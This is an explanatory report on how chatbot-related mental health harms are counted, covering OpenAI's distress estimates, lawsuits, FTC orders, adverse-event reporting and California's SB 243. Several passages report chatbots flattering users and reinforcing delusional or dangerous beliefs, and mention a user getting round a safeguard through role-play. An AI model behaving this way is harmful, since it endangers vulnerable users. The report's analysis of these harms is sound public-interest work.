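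The evidence that lawsuits change what companies do is mixed. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its plans earlier than intended. That is evidence of an effect on when the company spoke, but not necessarily on what it built. Altman published his plans for teenagers on 16 September, the day Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee. Yet OpenAI had introduced break reminders and GPT-5 before the Raines sued, and Altman announced looser rules for adults while their case was pending. Legal risk could still have influenced the earlier changes, because Sewell Setzer's mother had sued Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI's lawyers could see that their company might be sued next.

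The link between outside events and company policy is clearest for police referrals. OpenAI told Canadian ministers that under its new rules it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police. For parental controls, the families' lawyers could test OpenAI's account by asking for dated plans and staff messages from before August 2025. If these documents show that engineers were already building the alerts, the lawsuit at most sped up the work.

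## What is counted, and who is missing from the safety data

Researchers usually can't ask a court to make a company hand over dated plans and staff messages, as lawyers can. They depend on what people wrote down at the time, which varies with what those people thought went wrong.

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for most of every night, becomes convinced that his manager is spying on him, threatens her and ends up in hospital. His doctor diagnoses and treats mania, but may never ask about the chatbot. The company's staff regard the threat as misuse, so they log it as violent content and suspend his account. His sister thinks the chatbot reinforced his suspicions, and complains to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The crisis now appears in three unconnected records, and only the sister's complaint identifies the chatbot as a possible cause.

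Real records have similar gaps. The Vanderbilt search missed anyone whose notes didn't mention AI, and Bergson and colleagues think psychiatrists should now routinely ask patients about AI use. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI's staff considered reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police, the company's test was whether she posed a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". That test is sensible for a referral, but staff can apply it without asking how ChatGPT's replies were affecting her.

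Moderation logs also leave out people who break no rules. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. A user who spent weeks discussing his divine mission would have given them no reason to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

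### OpenAI's estimates of distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations, using written guides that define the signs of each kind of distress. OpenAI published the results that October. The table also includes The Decoder's head counts, calculated from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
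|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one kind of sign. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones, so a person who only hints at suicide isn't among the 1.2 million.

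OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures a lot. Suppose, for example, that 50 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and software detects 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 30 of the other users, the company would report 70 in 100,000, or 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 100, the company would report 0.14%, although the number of users showing signs is the same. OpenAI gave no error rates for its software, so outsiders can't tell how far the true figures might be from the published ones.

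The percentages describe a single week. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for a year would also be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The actual total must be somewhere between, and OpenAI could narrow the range by counting how many of these users reappear from week to week.

OpenAI also took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so the figures are weak evidence about the spring of 2025, when Adam Raine died and Michael Lines went into hospital. The company has cautioned that its later measurements may not be comparable with these. According to Chakarian, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. But researchers writing in August and October of that year were still citing the 2025 percentages for all users.

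Bergson and colleagues read too much into OpenAI's percentages when they write that their own estimate, 0.013% of people in mental health care, "converges" with them. Over more than three years, they counted patients whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to have worsened. OpenAI counted users and messages in one week, regardless of whether ChatGPT had played a part. The numbers could easily be similar by chance.

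### What a fair comparison would need

To learn whether ChatGPT causes distress, researchers would need to know how often similar people become distressed without it. They can't get this from OpenAI's estimates, because OpenAI has no messages to analyse from people who don't use ChatGPT. They would have to measure an outcome that hospitals or surveys record for both users and non-users, such as admissions for psychosis.

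The two groups would also need to be alike in age, psychiatric history, drug use and loneliness. Researchers would have to measure chatbot use before any symptoms appeared, since heavy use can be an early symptom. Even a careful study could miss a difference between the groups that nobody thought to measure.

An experiment would avoid that problem, but serious harm is so rare that most experiments are too small to detect it. In the study OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT daily for a month. If they resembled ChatGPT's users in general, the expected number showing signs of psychosis or mania in a typical week would be less than one.

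OpenAI could run a far larger experiment. It already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different users to see which they prefer, as it did before the flattering update of April 2025, and it could compare signs of delusion in the same way. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a doubling in the share of users showing these signs, from 0.07% to 0.14%, would take about 34,000 users of each version. Detecting a rise to 0.08% would take about 1.2 million per version, which is more than a university could recruit but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

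Such a test would show which version was worse, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. It would also need a measure other than the messages, because a chatbot that welcomes talk of conspiracies may draw more of it out of a person who was already deluded, and one that questions it may teach him to keep quiet. An ethical objection is that nobody should give people a version they expect to be harmful. But a company that already tests which version brings users back is exposing people to the risk anyway, and would do better to measure it.

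### Lawsuits, newspapers and support groups

People outside the companies mostly learn of harm from those who come forward. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI's much larger figure of 560,000 is consistent with this count because OpenAI estimated how many users showed possible signs of mental illness, while the reporters counted only crises they could find and describe. Reporters will never hear about most of the users in OpenAI's estimate.

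Lawsuits come from an even narrower group. To sue, a family needs a lawyer, an injury serious enough to justify the cost and, in practice, access to the chats. Adam Raine's father was able to unlock his son's phone, but a family that can't may never suspect that a chatbot was involved. People who recovered after a bad month, or who lost a marriage but not their health, are also unlikely to sue.

Support groups hear about some of these milder harms. The best known is the Human Line Project, which began in Canada in 2025 and collects accounts from people who say a chatbot harmed them or a relative. Such a group can notice patterns early, because people tell it things they might not tell a doctor. But its count grows with publicity as well as with harm. Few people would contact it if they use chatbots happily or blame something else for a breakdown.

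Chat logs from affected users are another valuable kind of evidence. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which researchers found that chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the researchers chose to study delusional users, they can describe how such conversations go, but not how many users have them.

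Incident databases draw mostly on news reports, so they offer little independent check. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, invites the public to submit reports of harm involving AI, but most of its entries rest on news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has a monitor that gathers incidents from the news automatically. Both therefore over-represent the deaths and lawsuits that the press prefers to cover, and usually lack people's medical histories, which news articles tend to omit. The same death can appear in a complaint, a dozen newspapers, a support group's files and two databases, so adding up the records would overstate the number of deaths.

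### What the FTC asked the companies

Regulators can demand information that companies would not volunteer. On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, and what they do to limit young people's use. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies.

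These orders could fill some of the largest gaps, because the FTC can ask such questions without first accusing a company of anything. It can also ask all seven companies the same questions and learn whether one looks for delusions while another counts only threats. But the orders concern young people, so the FTC may learn little about adults such as Stein-Erik Soelberg.

The public may also wait a long time for findings. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the staff report in September 2024. It does not seem to have published findings from the chatbot orders by early December 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports a separate investigation that had begun by the end of September 2026. Such an investigation may lead to a penalty without producing any statistics.

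### How doctors and patients report side effects

Medicines have a better system for recording harms that follow their use, called adverse event reporting. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the FDA runs a similar system in the United States. Doctors, patients and relatives can submit reports. They must identify themselves, the patient and the suspected medicine, and say what happened, but they don't have to prove that the medicine caused it. American drug companies must pass on reports of serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days.

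Regulators accept unproven reports because a single doctor can rarely tell a side effect from a coincidence. With thousands of reports pooled, regulators can look for reactions that come up unusually often with one drug. The same method would work for chatbots. If 12% of all reports about one model mentioned delusions, compared with 4% of reports about other models, the threefold difference would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody knew how many people used each model. The difference might still be misleading, for example if newspapers had just linked that model to delusions and prompted more people to report them.

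Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that regulators such as Britain's medicines agency could log mental health harms from AI in much the same way. They think recognising AI-associated psychosis would make this easier, but regulators could start without a new diagnosis, since people filing reports only have to describe what happened. A useful chatbot report might include the following.

| What to record | Why it matters |
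|---|---|
| The model, the dates and whether memory was on | Companies change chatbots without changing their names |
| Hours of use, including at night | It is the nearest thing to a dose, and a clue to lost sleep |
| When symptoms began and what followed | Illness may have come before the heavy use |
| Earlier diagnoses, medicines, drugs and recent stress | They may explain some or all of the harm |
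| Key messages from both sides | They can show how the chatbot replied and whether the user got round a safeguard |

A doctor or relative could fill in this form without deciding whether to blame the user, the illness or the product, and investigators could later test all three explanations against the same record. The form would work for both Adam Raine's case and that of the man who threatened his manager. Its main weakness is the last row, because only the user, the family or the company can supply the messages, and some people will not want to share them.

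### Why companies and users may not report harm

A company that measures harm also creates evidence that it knew about the harm. Michael Lines's lawyers cite OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania in their case against the company, and Gretchen Krueger's early tests now support the argument that OpenAI foresaw what would happen. A company that doesn't measure harm has fewer such documents to hand over. This protects it only partly, because courts also consider what a careful company should have known, but its lawyers might still prefer not to have the figures.

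There is little direct evidence that this fear has stopped anyone from measuring harm. OpenAI published its estimates two months after the Raines sued, when it could expect more lawsuits. It did not search for distress earlier in 2025, perhaps because it had other priorities or because nobody had thought of the problem as one for its investigators. The FDA has reduced the risk for drug companies by stating in its rules that a report is not necessarily an admission that the company's drug did harm. Legislators could adopt the same rule for chatbots, although families' lawyers could still use the underlying facts.

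Settlements can also keep evidence from the public. When Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Sewell Setzer's mother, they avoided a trial at which lawyers could have read his conversations aloud and questioned the engineers. Parties to a settlement often agree to keep documents confidential. Families may want this as much as companies do, because the chats can contain very private things their children wrote.

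Some harm goes unrecorded because the person never mentions it. Stigma keeps some people silent, and those who are still deluded may not think anything went wrong. Relatives can report for them, but people who live alone may have no one to do so, and isolation seems to be one of the risk factors for harm.

Privacy limits what even a company can learn. While resisting a demand from The New York Times for users' chats, OpenAI said it planned to encrypt messages so that not even OpenAI could read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach a small team of reviewers. OpenAI could still count what its software flagged, but if staff couldn't read an ordinary sample of messages, they would find it much harder to discover what the software missed.

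Companies can share some information without sharing anyone's chats. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, anonymised insights into how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health. Transluce used them to make its simulated users more realistic, then ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 chatbot versions from several companies. It reported in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide, the kind of request Adam Raine made. These tests are good evidence of how chatbots behave, but they can't show how many people come to harm because the users are simulated.

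### What California will collect

California's SB 243, as published by LegiScan, will require chatbot companies to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Each report must state how many times the company referred users to a crisis service in the preceding calendar year, and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from engaging with users about suicide. The reports may not include anything else or any information that identifies users, and the office must post data from them on its website.

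Since the first reports will cover 2026, companies should already be counting. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises them that they will need logs that can give an accurate total.

The total will be hard to interpret. A million referrals could mean that a company has many users in danger, that its detection is unusually good, or that its software shows a helpline number whenever someone mentions death. The company doesn't have to disclose how many people use its chatbot, so nobody will be able to calculate a rate from its report. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine alone would have added more than 100 referrals to the total, and the report would not have included his death.

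SB 243 also requires companies to measure suicidal thinking using "evidence-based methods", though Daily Journal points out that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. But the results are not on the list of things companies must report to the state, and the law forbids companies to add anything to that list.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, "whether expressed by the user or prompted by the chatbot", according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. That distinction would have made the chatbot's part visible in official statistics. The final law requires them to count referrals instead, which record a user's distress and the company's help but not anything harmful the chatbot said.

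Adam's Law leaves this reporting duty unchanged but comes closer to treating harm as a product failure. According to GovBuddy's text, companies that accept child users must let outsiders report safety incidents to them from July 2027. By January 2028, the state attorney general must also set up a way for consumers to complain about companion chatbots, and nothing in that provision limits it to children. But the law doesn't require companies to pass on the incidents they hear about, or anyone to publish a total.

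The law also makes companies keep relevant conversations for at least three years if they have notified a parent of an imminent threat, or if they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations". If a court reads that phrase to mean "because of the conversations", a company that attributes a death to depression could argue that it never had to keep the chats, which might be the only evidence that could prove it wrong. Legislators could avoid this by requiring companies to keep the records whenever they learn of a child's death or serious self-harm, whatever they think caused it.

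### The case against collecting more

The strongest objection to wider data collection is the loss of privacy. If a company had to send every worrying conversation to a regulator, it would have to scan more messages and store more private information, and a leak could be disastrous for the people involved. If some users stopped confiding in chatbots as a result, the figures would also understate the harm.

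People may also misuse the figures. The United States accepts reports of harm after vaccination without proof of cause, and vaccine opponents have repeatedly presented the raw count of reported deaths as deaths caused by vaccines. Chatbot figures would be open to the same misuse, particularly by lawyers and campaigners who already treat OpenAI's estimates of distress as estimates of harm. Regulators can explain the limits of unproven reports, but more people will see a large number than will read the explanation.

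A register of harms would also leave out the benefits. Regulators can weigh reports about a medicine against trials in which it helped patients, but ChatGPT was released without comparable trials. Nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the research office that serves Congress. Some of them may have found help they would not otherwise have sought, and a register that recorded only those who got worse could lead legislators to take that help away.

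Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against moral panic and a patchwork of state laws that would complicate compliance. Fifty different reporting forms would be expensive, especially for small companies, and would produce figures that nobody could compare. But Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, also wants more transparency. So does JCOTS, the Virginia commission, because companies know far more about their chatbots than the public or independent researchers do.

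These objections are convincing against sending people's conversations to the state. They are much weaker against voluntary reports from patients and families, who can decide what to disclose, and they do not justify withholding totals that companies already have. California could learn a good deal without collecting more private messages if it asked each company for its number of users, its detection software's error rates and the results of the measurements that SB 243 already requires.
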